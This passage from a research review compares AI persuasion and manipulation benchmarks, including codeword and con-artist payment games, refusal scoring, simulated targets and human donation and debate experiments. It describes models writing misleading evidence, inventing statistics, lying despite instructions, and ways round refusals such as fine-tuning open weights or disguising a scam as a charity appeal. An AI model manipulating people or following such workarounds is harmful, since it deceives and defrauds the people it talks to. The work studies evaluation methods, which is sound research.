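Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game. OpenAI left some results out of its cards because its models did not refuse this game, but evidently not every developer's models will play it. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused nearly every payment game, as did GPT-OSS-120B. Dementaviciute and colleagues score a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody.

This makes Claude Fable 5.1 look like one of the weakest persuaders in the study, though it is one of the strongest. It was among the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. Its last-place finishes don't show how well it would play the games if it tried.

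To see how much refusals matter, Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked the models again without the refused or empty attempts. The average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the rise came from one of the 120 scores in the comparison, Claude Fable 5.1's score in the codeword game, and nearly all the rest came from the payment game.

So refusals explain part of the disagreement, but 0.34 is still low. The researchers could count only open refusals, though, and a model can also refuse without saying so.

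### Ability and willingness

The researchers looked for hidden refusals in the false-claim test, where they are easy to recognise. The tested model gets a question and a wrong answer, and writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. It does this for 120 questions with eleven strategies, such as appealing to authority or to what most people think. The target reads each paragraph and answers the question. The tested model's score is the share of the target's replies that contain the wrong answer.

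GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting both open and hidden refusals, the models' refusal rates ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that refused more often tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.81), so the test had mostly been ranking them by how often they were willing to lie.

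When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false answer, it succeeded 91% of the time, while the median for the fifteen models was 63%. But a more persuasive model can score much lower overall if it often declines to argue. A model that argues as asked in 36% of its paragraphs and succeeds with 91% of those would score about 33% overall. A hypothetical model that declines 12% of the time and succeeds with 63% of the rest would score about 55%.

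Scoring only the paragraphs in which the models did the task raises the false-claim ranking's average correlation with the other seven reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

The 91% may somewhat overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. If a model corrects the most blatant falsehoods and goes along with obscure ones, the paragraphs that remain are the easier cases. GPT-4.1-mini, which played the target, also labelled the paragraphs and may have misjudged some. Correcting for either problem probably wouldn't restore the original ranking, but both make the figure only a rough measure of ability.

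A model's score in either game depends on both its ability to manipulate and its willingness to do so. In their experiments with people, Akbulut and colleagues measure a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy.

### Reading a low score as safe

A low score in one of the games doesn't show that a released model is a poor manipulator. The score could equally come from a very good manipulator that declines to play, and the results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that such models exist.

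If the question is what the released model does when someone plainly asks it to manipulate, a refusal is a real result and zero is a reasonable score for it. In that case, one could argue that refusing is what a developer wants, and that the public is safe from a model that won't manipulate people.

But this protection depends on the models continuing to refuse. Anyone can run GPT-OSS-120B on their own hardware, so a swindler can train it further to stop it refusing, much as OpenAI did with the version of o3-mini that got money in 79% of its games. A swindler might also get round a refusal by changing the instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses to act as a con artist, but it is excellent at honest persuasion, and someone could ask it to write a moving appeal for a dog shelter without telling it that the shelter doesn't exist.

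A developer can separate the two explanations by testing a pre-mitigation version, as OpenAI sometimes did. Outside researchers usually have only the released model, but they can still count the refusals and report them separately from the score, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend. They can also read a sample of the conversations to find models that stop trying without explicitly refusing.

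Refusals may have played little part in xAI's low codeword scores, because xAI removed the safeguards before testing. The weak agreement between tests is a bigger problem for xAI's argument that a low codeword score makes a significant risk unlikely. The codeword and payment rankings have a correlation of about 0.17, so the payment ranking would be hard to guess from the codeword ranking, even though both games have a model as the victim. Fraud and propaganda have less in common with the codeword game than the payment game does.

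### General capability

More capable models may persuade better, so a persuasion test is not necessarily faulty if they score higher on it. But a developer learns nothing new from a persuasion score that only duplicates the result of a reasoning test. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore gave all fifteen models 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and the 541 prompts of IFEval, which tests instruction following. They averaged the two results into a capability score.

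The codeword ranking has a correlation of 0.58 with this score. The correlation must be stronger among models that play the game, because Claude Fable 5.1 ranks third on capability but has no wins. The published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 for the other fourteen models.

This supports OpenAI's early remark that more intelligent models seemed to do better at the codeword game, at least across a range from tiny to frontier models. It doesn't show that more intelligent models are better at manipulating, because a weak model may lose when it loses track of the rule and says the codeword itself, or when it can't follow a plan for fifteen messages. The codeword ranking correlates about as well with the instruction-following test as with the reasoning test. A correlation over such a wide range also doesn't help much in comparing two strong models, as the results for deep research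 and the Grok models suggest.

The payment ranking has a correlation of −0.04 with capability, so a developer could not predict it from reasoning or instruction-following. This is partly because two fairly capable models refused. But even if those two had finished last and the other thirteen had finished exactly in order of capability, the correlation would have been about 0.57. Capability must therefore also have been a poor guide to how the other thirteen ranked.

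The study does not establish why some of the stronger models scored low. They may have declined the task without saying so, which the researchers did not measure in this game. Or they may have asked for less money. GPT-4.5 got its high payment rate in OpenAI's tests by requesting two or three dollars, and a model that did the same here would score low because the score is based on dollars received. Ranking the models by payment rate might have given quite different results.

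Capability also accounts for some of the agreement among the other tests. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that the capability score predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between the opinion and meat-reduction rankings fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so capability accounts for essentially all of their agreement. The researchers repeated the adjustment with 2,000 random orderings of the models, and only about 1% of these changed the average as much.

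Willingness is also related to capability, at least in the false-claim test, where more capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76). *CogManip* (2026) reports something close to the opposite, using an AI judge to score how much thirteen models use fifteen manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 scored clearly higher than the rest. All four are among the five models with more than 1,420 points on a public leaderboard of general quality, and the paper suggests that stronger capabilities may increase the risk of manipulation.

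The exception is GPT-5.4, which ranked second on the leaderboard among the models compared but was not one of the four. The cut-off of 1,420 is also just below DeepSeek V3.2's 1,424 points, so the pattern may be less clear than it appears. Perhaps willingness depends more on how each developer trains its models than on how capable they are. In that case, capable models would be seen declining only in samples where more of the top models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

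### Six settings within one framework

The nine tests might disagree because they came from eight groups, which wrote their prompts and scoring rules differently. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) avoid this problem in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* by building all six settings themselves, but the rankings from those settings agree even less.

Six models were tested in 13,590 scenarios. In one setting, two models divide 100 tokens and each can overstate how much it values them. In another, the tested model sells a product whose defects it knows, and a scripted buyer asks it factual questions. The remaining settings are a debate in front of three model jurors, a village with a shared pool of money, a committee in which the tested model has a private tie to one candidate, and an email inbox containing complaints that the company wants removed.

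Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission. For each of the first five settings they designed, they ranked the models by how often each one manipulated when permitted. The average rank correlation over the ten pairs of settings is 0.055. Four of the ten correlations are negative, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling.

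These rankings mostly measure how readily a model manipulates, not how well. In the sales setting, for instance, a false answer counts whether or not the buyer believes it. The result therefore suggests that willingness to manipulate is not a single trait. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost no emails even when it was free to, while four of the other five models hid many. But it ranked in the middle as a seller, debater and committee member.

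The effect of explicit permission varied widely between settings. It was large in the village, where a model can promise to contribute and then keep its money. Permission had little effect in the sales setting, where product quality mattered most because a model selling a sound product has nothing to hide. Each of OpenAI's games uses one scenario with one set of instructions, so it can't show how a model would respond if either changed.

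Six models are too few for reliable rank correlations. When two rankings of six models are unrelated, their correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 from chance alone, compared with 0.27 for fifteen models. The village ranking also depends on only 18 games per model with permission to manipulate. The individual correlations are therefore weak evidence. The average is more reliable, but all ten pairs use the same six models, and the rankings might have agreed more for a different six. Still, two groups using different methods have now found little agreement between manipulation tests.

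### Limits of the comparison

Dementaviciute and colleagues looked for explanations by grouping their eight reliable tests in eighteen ways, for example by topic, by length of conversation or by who does the scoring. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation is among the clearest. The gap in agreement has a *p*-value of 0.036. There are only 56 ways to pick three tests out of eight, and that is the value one gets if two of them, including the real one, give a gap at least that large.

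With eighteen groupings to try, though, one was fairly likely to look good by chance, and correcting for that raises the *p*-value to 0.39. The gap also shrinks by about two thirds once the researchers account for either refusals or capability. They call the pattern indicative, and a ninth or tenth manipulation test could easily change it. The average of 0.25 is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 that reflects the choice of models.

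The games differed slightly from OpenAI's versions. The payment game ended after the first gift, so the con artist could not ask for more. If the target mentioned a sum without using the payment tag, another model read the message and decided how much the target had given. Token limits cut some replies short, mostly those of models that reason before they answer. The researchers checked several of their changes one at a time but did not rerun any of the nine tests in its full original form.

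A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are or whether any of the models is good enough to worry about. The best con artist of the fifteen would rank first whether it took $60 a game or $6.

The choice of target may matter most. GPT-4.1-mini is an undemanding opponent, and if it gives in to every competent persuader, the strong models will all score near the top and chance will decide their order. That could contribute to the lack of agreement among the frontier models. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran the opinion and harmless-request tests with a small Claude model as the target, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. They did not do this for either game, but *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* varies the target in both, with 100 games for each pairing of models.

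## How far the score depends on the model being manipulated

Every win rate or payment rate depends on both models, so a rise may come from a target that is easier to manipulate instead of a better manipulator. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o while using it as the target, but Dementaviciute and colleagues used a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1-mini that later updates could not change.

But a target that never changes may become too easy as the tested models improve. In a very simple picture of the codeword game, the odds of a win depend on two numbers:

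odds of winning = skill of the tested model / resistance of the target

Suppose one model has even odds against a target and another has odds of 4 to 1, so they win 50% and 80% of their games. Against a target with a sixteenth of the resistance, their odds are 16 to 1 and 64 to 1, and they win 94% and 98%. Over 50 games, that is about 47 wins for one and 49 for the other, a difference that could easily be luck, although one model is still four times as skilled as the other.

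If targets differ only in how hard they are to manipulate, changing the target moves every score but doesn't change the order of the tested models. A tester could then switch to a harder target when scores bunch together near 100%. It would be a much bigger problem if flattery worked on one target and statistics on another, because the order of the tested models would then depend on which target the tester chose.

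### Both games with two targets

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen, Griffiths and Henderson varied the target in both games. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and two Llama models (70 billion and 8 billion parameters). Each model played 100 games of each kind against GPT-5 and 100 against the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

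They also varied how the targets changed their minds. Some targets got no instructions, while others had to follow a mathematical rule from research on how people revise their beliefs. To compare the rules, suppose the target starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the dog shelter is real, then reads a message that a real shelter would be four times as likely to send as a fraudster would.

| Rule | What the target does | Belief that the shelter is real |
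|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Multiplies its starting odds of 1 to 4 by the full strength of the message, 4 | 50% |
| Affine distortion | Stops halfway between its starting belief and the Bayesian answer | 35% |
| Motivated updating | Clings to its starting belief when a message is weak and moves further when it is strong; here it moves a quarter of the way | 28% |
| Grether's model, underreacting | Treats the message as only twice as likely from a real shelter | 33% |
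| Grether's model, overreacting | Treats the message as sixteen times as likely from a real shelter | 80% |
| Grether's model, neglecting the starting odds | Treats its starting odds as 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 4 | 67% |

Grether's model covers the last three cases with one formula, in which *α* sets the weight of the starting odds and *β* the weight of the message:

new odds = (starting odds)^*α* × (strength of message)^*β*

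When *α* and *β* are both 1, the formula gives the Bayesian answer. The underreacting target in the table has a *β* of 0.5, the overreacting one has a *β* of 2, and the one that neglects its starting odds has an *α* of 0.5. If each target gave $10 whenever it put the probability that the shelter was real above 60%, the same message would get money from two of the six.

Cheng and colleagues chart the mean donation and codeword score for each pair but don't give the values. They write that the larger models, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, did well in both games whatever the mix of targets. But in their breakdown by rule, Claude Sonnet 4 posed "minimal risk" to Bayesian targets, although it was very successful against others, particularly those following Grether's model. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B manipulated targets of every type.

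Claude Sonnet 4 must fall well behind GPT-OSS-120B when the targets are Bayesian, so the order of the tested models changes at least somewhat with the target's rule. Cheng and colleagues do not calculate a rank correlation. With 100 games per pair, a codeword score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so models with similar scores could swap places by chance.

### Targets that knew there was a codeword

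In the codeword game, Cheng and colleagues count a "hit" whenever the target says the codeword before the end, without judging whether the target had worked out what the word was. The scores are therefore not win rates, and they need more caution than the donations.

In the published examples, the target works out the codeword. In one game the codeword was "suede", and GPT-OSS-120B opened by asking about materials for shoes. The target, which had been told to be Bayesian, asked whether leather, suede or something softer wore best. GPT-OSS-120B then wrote at length about suede. In its reasoning, the target estimated a roughly 90% chance that "suede" was the codeword. It praised suede in its reply because it believed it would be rewarded for using the right word.

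Cheng and colleagues' scoring counted this as a hit, but GPT-OSS-120B would almost certainly have lost under OpenAI's rules, since the target only had to name the word it had already guessed. A target following the motivated rule did much the same with "blueberry", after a hint about a fruit with a midnight hue. These targets were helping the tested model in a guessing game, where heavy hints are an advantage. All the examples involve targets with a rule to follow, so targets without instructions may have behaved more like OpenAI's unsuspecting partner.

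The payment examples are closer to the original game, but they show that a rule for changing beliefs does not determine how much the target gives. One target underreacted to evidence, with a *β* of 0.17, and chose to give $40 after each of the first two appeals. After the third, its rule was the same but it calculated the gift differently, reasoning that its satisfaction from helping would be the same however much it gave, so the best gift was nothing.

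A Bayesian target can also be conned. In another game, GPT-OSS-120B, playing the con artist, cited a favorable report from a charity watchdog and a sponsor who would match every dollar. The target mistakenly judged this credible and gave $20, then settled on $30 when the con artist improved the offer. Bayes' rule specifies how much to update on reliable evidence, but the target must still decide whether a stranger's evidence is reliable.

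Rankings can depend on the target's instructions even when the target is always the same model. In the meat-reduction test that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on fifteen models, GPT-4.1-mini played two simulated people. The rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did better with one person tended, if anything, to do worse with the other. Each ranking rests on only 40 conversations per model, and a correlation of that size among fifteen models could be chance, but the results give no sign that the two versions of the test measured the same skill.

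### Firmer numbers from the courtroom

Cheng and colleagues report more figures for a third game, which they built from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model being tested plays the prosecution and tries to raise the court's belief that the defendant is guilty. That belief starts at 0.5, so it can rise by at most 0.5.

Three small models trained as prosecutors, each in two versions. One version practised only on Bayesian courts and the other on a mixture of rules. GPT-5-mini then played the court for all six, first with a mixture of rules and then with Grether's model, using values of *α* and *β* estimated from real verdicts. The table gives the average rise in belief.

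| Prosecutor | Courts it practised on | Mixture of rules | Values from real verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mixture | 0.456 | 0.390 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixture | 0.455 | 0.440 |
| Mistral 7B | Bayesian | 0.445 | 0.419 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mixture | 0.443 | 0.344 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayesian | 0.406 | 0.257 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian | 0.397 | 0.204 |

The two columns rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and only the top three change places. The gaps between scores change much more than the order. The two versions of Llama are 0.05 apart in the mixture column and 0.18 apart in the other, so a tester who used only the mixture would greatly underestimate how much the wider training had helped.

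The breakdown by rule also shows that an overly easy target can hide differences between prosecutors. Three of the six reached the maximum of 0.500 against courts that overreact when evidence fits together as a story. The same three scored 0.35, 0.45 and 0.48 against courts with motivated updating, so one was clearly weaker than the other two, or at least less reliable.

### Whether these targets behave like people

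Cheng and colleagues compared their simulated decision-makers with human decisions only in the court cases. They used 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions to estimate how strongly each session's court weighed its starting belief and the evidence, and how sure it had to be to convict. Language models then judged cases from ten of the sessions. Some had the estimated numbers in their instructions, and others had a description in words of a person with the same tendencies.

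Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% of the real verdicts with the numbers and 71% with the description. GPT-5.4 improved from 74% to 78% with the numbers. Five of the seven models did better with the numbers, while the two Llama models did slightly worse. The comparison probably makes the numbers look more useful than they are, because Cheng and colleagues seem to have estimated them from the same sessions they used for the test.

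None of this shows that the targets in the codeword and payment games behaved like people. The seven models did not include GPT-5 or GPT-5-nano, and no one compared those two models' donations or use of codewords with human players'. A court weighing evidence against a third party is also in a very different position from a person being asked for money by a stranger.

The targets may not even have followed their rules. GPT-5 clearly responded to them in the court cases. When the strongest evidence came first, it convicted in 87% of cases after one round as a Bayesian and in 26% under affine distortion, where its instructions also inclined it towards innocence. But smaller models often failed to follow the rules, and GPT-5-nano is a small model. GPT-5-mini also had trouble. When it played courts with affine distortion, the trained prosecutors raised its belief by 0.25 to 0.29 on average, although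 a court that applied the rule exactly could have moved by only about 0.125 with the range of settings that Cheng and colleagues describe.

### Influence between agents at work

The target also matters in more realistic tasks. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that try to influence each other in five office and research settings. In three of them, the target reviews something it should reject: a proposal that conflicts with a data protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its registered method. In the other two, the agents are equals that negotiate a meeting time or share a research project.

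Smith and colleagues told the tested model to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with those from runs without that instruction. In the three review settings, six tested models each tried to influence Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. This gave 54 combinations of tested model, target and setting for each form of influence, with 100 runs per scenario under each condition.

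| Instruction | More approvals | Fewer approvals | No significant effect | No approvals to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 29 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Deceive | 32 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Coerce | 14 | 3 | 30 | 7 |

On average, the instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19 and the instruction to coerce by 6. Many pairs showed no detectable effect, however. Some of them may have had a modest effect that the study missed, because it could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 13 to 25 points in a single combination.

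The averages also reflect some persistence. A run without the instruction ended at the target's first decision, whereas a tested model that was trying to influence the target could continue after a rejection. Many of the "persuaders" also lied, although they were instructed not to. In the review settings, they made false claims in 57% of their conversations.

The choice of target mattered most visibly in the negotiation over a meeting time. Telling a model to persuade lowered its score in five of the six pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target, but raised it in seven of the twelve pairs with the other two targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer a compromise, which the tested model turned down, and they ended with no meeting. A tester who used only Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have concluded that these models negotiate worse when told to persuade. The effect of deception depended less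 on the target here, raising the score in 15 of the 18 pairs and lowering it in none.

In the shared research project, which used a different set of models, the tested model tried to draw its partner into an unproductive line of work. It had a significant effect in 12 of 23 pairs. The largest effect was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 paired with another copy of itself, which raised the share of runs in which the partner changed direction by more than 62 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore very easy to manipulate in this setting, although it was hard to manipulate in another.

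Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of the models as persuaders in the review settings, and they conclude that a model's ability does not transfer reliably from one counterpart or setting to another. Their tasks differ from OpenAI's games, so their numbers cannot be used to correct the payment or win rates from those games. Their results make it unlikely, though, that a single skill score for the persuader and a single resistance score for its target could describe every pair of models.

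### Better targets and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use several targets and publish a score for each. If a new model beats its predecessor against all of them, a quirk of one target is unlikely to explain the improvement. Token use rises in proportion to the number of targets. At the rate of the 20-game trial of the public codeword game, 1,600 games against each of three targets would take more than 400 million tokens. A tester could keep one old target to track the trend and add harder ones as the scores approach 100%. But developers train language models on much the same text, so several targets may share a weakness that people don't have, and similar results across them would not reveal it.

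Warning the target takes almost no extra work, because the public payment game already includes instructions that do this. The warning makes the game harder, which helps to distinguish between strong models. But if the warned target never pays, every con artist scores zero and the test again fails to distinguish between them.

A target that resists one approach may still give in to another. When the targets in Smith and colleagues' review settings rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually wrote that it had no bearing on their decision. Lies worked better. When models were told to deceive, conversations with a false claim ended in approval 43% of the time and those without one 27% of the time, though other differences between the conversations could explain part of the gap.

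People can still be persuaded after being put on their guard. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, volunteers who had taken a short course in how language models work had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who had not. If half of the untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be too. A warned model that always refuses would therefore be a poor stand-in for people, although the course did not warn volunteers about a particular swindler.

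Fitting the target to human data deals with this more directly, but the data has to be collected. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses arguments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. A researcher can show a model the same arguments and check whether they persuade it where they persuaded the person. A similar record for the payment game would need data from many people who had faced the same con artists, including those who paid nothing. Even then, the fit would hold only for the kinds of appeal in the record, and a new model might use others.

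*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a test in which a judge model scores how human a simulated target seems, based on the style of its messages, its hesitations and how its beliefs shift from turn to turn. A target could score well on all of these and still fall for different lies than a person would.

Using human players avoids the problem of imitation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a perfectly rational automated target with people, which reduced experimental control somewhat. Its reasoning is that a rational program responds only to information that bears on its goals, so a persuader has to work out what the program knows and wants. People may also yield to an appeal to emotion or authority, or volunteer what they want without being asked, so a model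 that did badly against the program could do well against people.

Even there, the people were playing a part, with values the experimenters had assigned, so the experiment could not show how they would guard their own money. To limit the expense, a developer could use human players only to check the automated target, by having both face the same models and comparing the two rankings. With six models and 100 people for each, that would take 600 volunteers, and each payment rate would still have a margin of error of up to 10 points. The developer would also have to repeat the check periodically, because the target's ranking might no longer match people's once models persuade in new ways.

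## Experiments in which models persuade real people

In its September 2024 system card for the o1 models, OpenAI reports two tests in which people scored persuasive writing. It also ran both games on the same versions of the models, so it had the data for a small check of the games against human judgement from the start.

### Human ratings of the o1 models

In one test, OpenAI collected posts from the forum ChangeMyView, such as one arguing that guests should take their shoes off by default, along with human replies that had proved persuasive. Each model wrote its own replies to the posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human's or a model's reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these grades to calculate a percentile for each model, which is the chance that a random reply from the model got a higher grade than a random human reply. A score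 of 50% means the model did as well as the human writers, and OpenAI treated anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

The other test uses short political messages for social media. OpenAI had an o1 model and GPT-4o write messages from the same prompt and for the same side, and people picked the one they found more persuasive. GPT-4o is the baseline, so its win rate is 50% by definition. The table shows the results of both tests with each version's rank in the two games, using the payment rate to rank versions in the payment game.

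| Model version | ChangeMyView percentile | Political win rate against GPT-4o | Place in codeword game | Place in payment game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, post-mitigation | 81.8% | 53.9% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 75.7% | 48.8% | 1 | 1 |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation | 69.5% | 46.8% | 4 | 5 |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 68.4% | 48.3% | 3 | 2 |

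People rated both versions of o1-mini below GPT-4o on both writing tests, but both versions scored higher than GPT-4o in the codeword game. In the payment game, o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4o only before mitigation. The released version came last, though by four payments in 1,000 games.

The two writing tests have a rank correlation of 0.9 with each other. Their correlations with the codeword game are 0.1 and 0.2, and with the payment game −0.1 and 0.2. The models' results in either game would therefore have been almost no help in predicting how people would rate their writing.

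But five versions can't prove much. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five has a standard error of 0.5, and these five versions include only three models, two of which appear twice. The table also shows a correlation of 0.8 between the two games, whereas Dementaviciute and colleagues found almost no relation between them across fifteen models. If the table is that misleading about how well the games agree with each other, it could be just as misleading about how well they agree with people. Among the three released models, the payment game gives the same order as the human raters, which would happen by chance one time in six.

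A deeper problem with using these ratings as a check is that the evaluators were grading replies out of five, which is different from being persuaded by them. The evaluators didn't have to hold the opinion in the original post, and OpenAI did not measure whether they changed their minds. They were also looking for persuasion, while manipulation works best on people who aren't. An evaluator might give a poor grade to a message about a dog shelter with no heating, while a reader who believed it might still give ten dollars. So the mismatch in the table could mean that either the games or the writing grades are a poor guide to how well a model manipulates people.

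### Asking people for real money

To find out whether people act on what a model tells them, researchers have to give them something to do. The experiments with people that most closely resemble the payment game involve donations to charity. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one called Money Talks, in which a model tried to persuade people to give money away. They tested the first Gemini models, which Google has long since replaced.

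*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more recent experiment. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,888 people online. Each had a text conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Of these, 1,528 talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers. The remaining 341 talked to an AI about a neutral topic, to show what people would give without persuasion. The researchers did not tell anyone whether their partner was human.

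The canvassers could be expected to perform well, since they came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The gap of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio is much less precise, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed at 14.7 pence, the model would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that range and a little over twice as effective at the high end.

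The outcome, the share of the available money that people gave, is almost the same as the payment game's extraction rate. The important difference is that Hackenburg and colleagues included a neutral chat, which let them subtract the gifts people would have made anyway. OpenAI reports no run in which the con artist made no appeal, so some of the gifts in its games may have come from a target that was already inclined to give.

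As with GPT-4.5 and deep research, the result depends on the measure. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but Claude's donors gave about 13 pence more than the canvassers' donors. A tester who looked only at the payment rate would have missed most of the difference.

The canvassers' pay makes the experiment look more favourable to them than it was. They had to type, without pasting in prepared text, and they could not start writing until their partner had replied. The stakes were also small. AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36 each on average, and people may be much more careful with £36 than with a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the model or the canvassers.

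### Whether the persuasion was honest

Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain with concrete facts what a donation achieves, and the charity and the donations were real, so this was not a scam. If the facts were correct, it was rational persuasion. The result therefore shows that a current model can persuade people to give small sums to a good cause, but not that it can get them to give money to a shelter that doesn't exist.

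False claims may persuade people as well as true ones, though. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran three experiments on political opinions, using an automated fact-checker to look for inaccurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, but participants could hardly tell. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

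Other researchers have told models to lie. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work up to October 2025, describes an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which models invented plausible statistics and used them in debates tailored to the other person. These debates shifted people's positions significantly more than ordinary human arguments did. The human arguments had neither the tailoring nor the invented statistics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lying, but it suggests that lying doesn't make models much less persuasive.

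Neither result involves someone lying to take money from the person they are talking to. People may check a claim about immigration less carefully than a stranger's reasons for wanting their savings. The evidence on opinions makes a successful con by a model more plausible, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed.

### How models beat debating champions

The three experiments on opinions give a clearer idea of which skills a model needs to persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with the change after a neutral chat. Altogether they analysed 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people.

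| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had each spent about eight hours on paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them practised with a tool that let them chat with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose slightly, to 9.7 points, but the models stayed about 4 points ahead.

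The gap did close when Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to about the debaters' length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% interval of less than 2 points either way. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved.

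These results cast doubt on the codeword game as a measure of danger to people. Filling long messages with facts made models persuasive in these experiments, but it may well be a disadvantage in that game, as it perhaps was for deep research.

GPT-4o can take in 294 words at once, without getting tired or skipping to the end as some people would. A con artist that depends on long messages might therefore do better against GPT-4o than against those people, so the payment game may not be the better match it seems to be.

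Two experiments on people may rank models differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effect on attitudes did not correlate with its effect on behaviour, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. A game's ranking of models might therefore match the ranking from one human experiment but not another.

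Unlike either game, experiments like these can compare models with human persuaders, as the risk levels in OpenAI's old framework required. In text, the models in the table clearly exceeded the Medium level. It is harder to say whether they reached High, which required the persuasiveness of someone who can change a whole country, because winning a debating championship isn't evidence of that ability.

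When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Conversations with a hidden aim

Versions of the codeword game played with people are harder to find. Google DeepMind's original version was played with people, but the company's 2023 paper reports no scores from it. Phuong and colleagues also described hidden-agenda tests, in which a model chatted with people while pursuing a goal it hid from them.

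The large Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues has a similar feature. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as getting someone to support a policy, prefer one of two invented food supplements, or put more money into the riskier of two invented funds. In one version, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or making things up. A third group of participants read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to the model. The table shows how the conversations compared with the cards.

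| Topic | Strengthened an existing belief | Reversed a belief | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More than the cards | More than the cards | More than the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | More than the cards, especially when told to manipulate | More than the cards | No clear difference | More than the cards |
| Health | Less than the cards when not told to manipulate | More than the cards only when told to manipulate | No clear difference | No clear difference |

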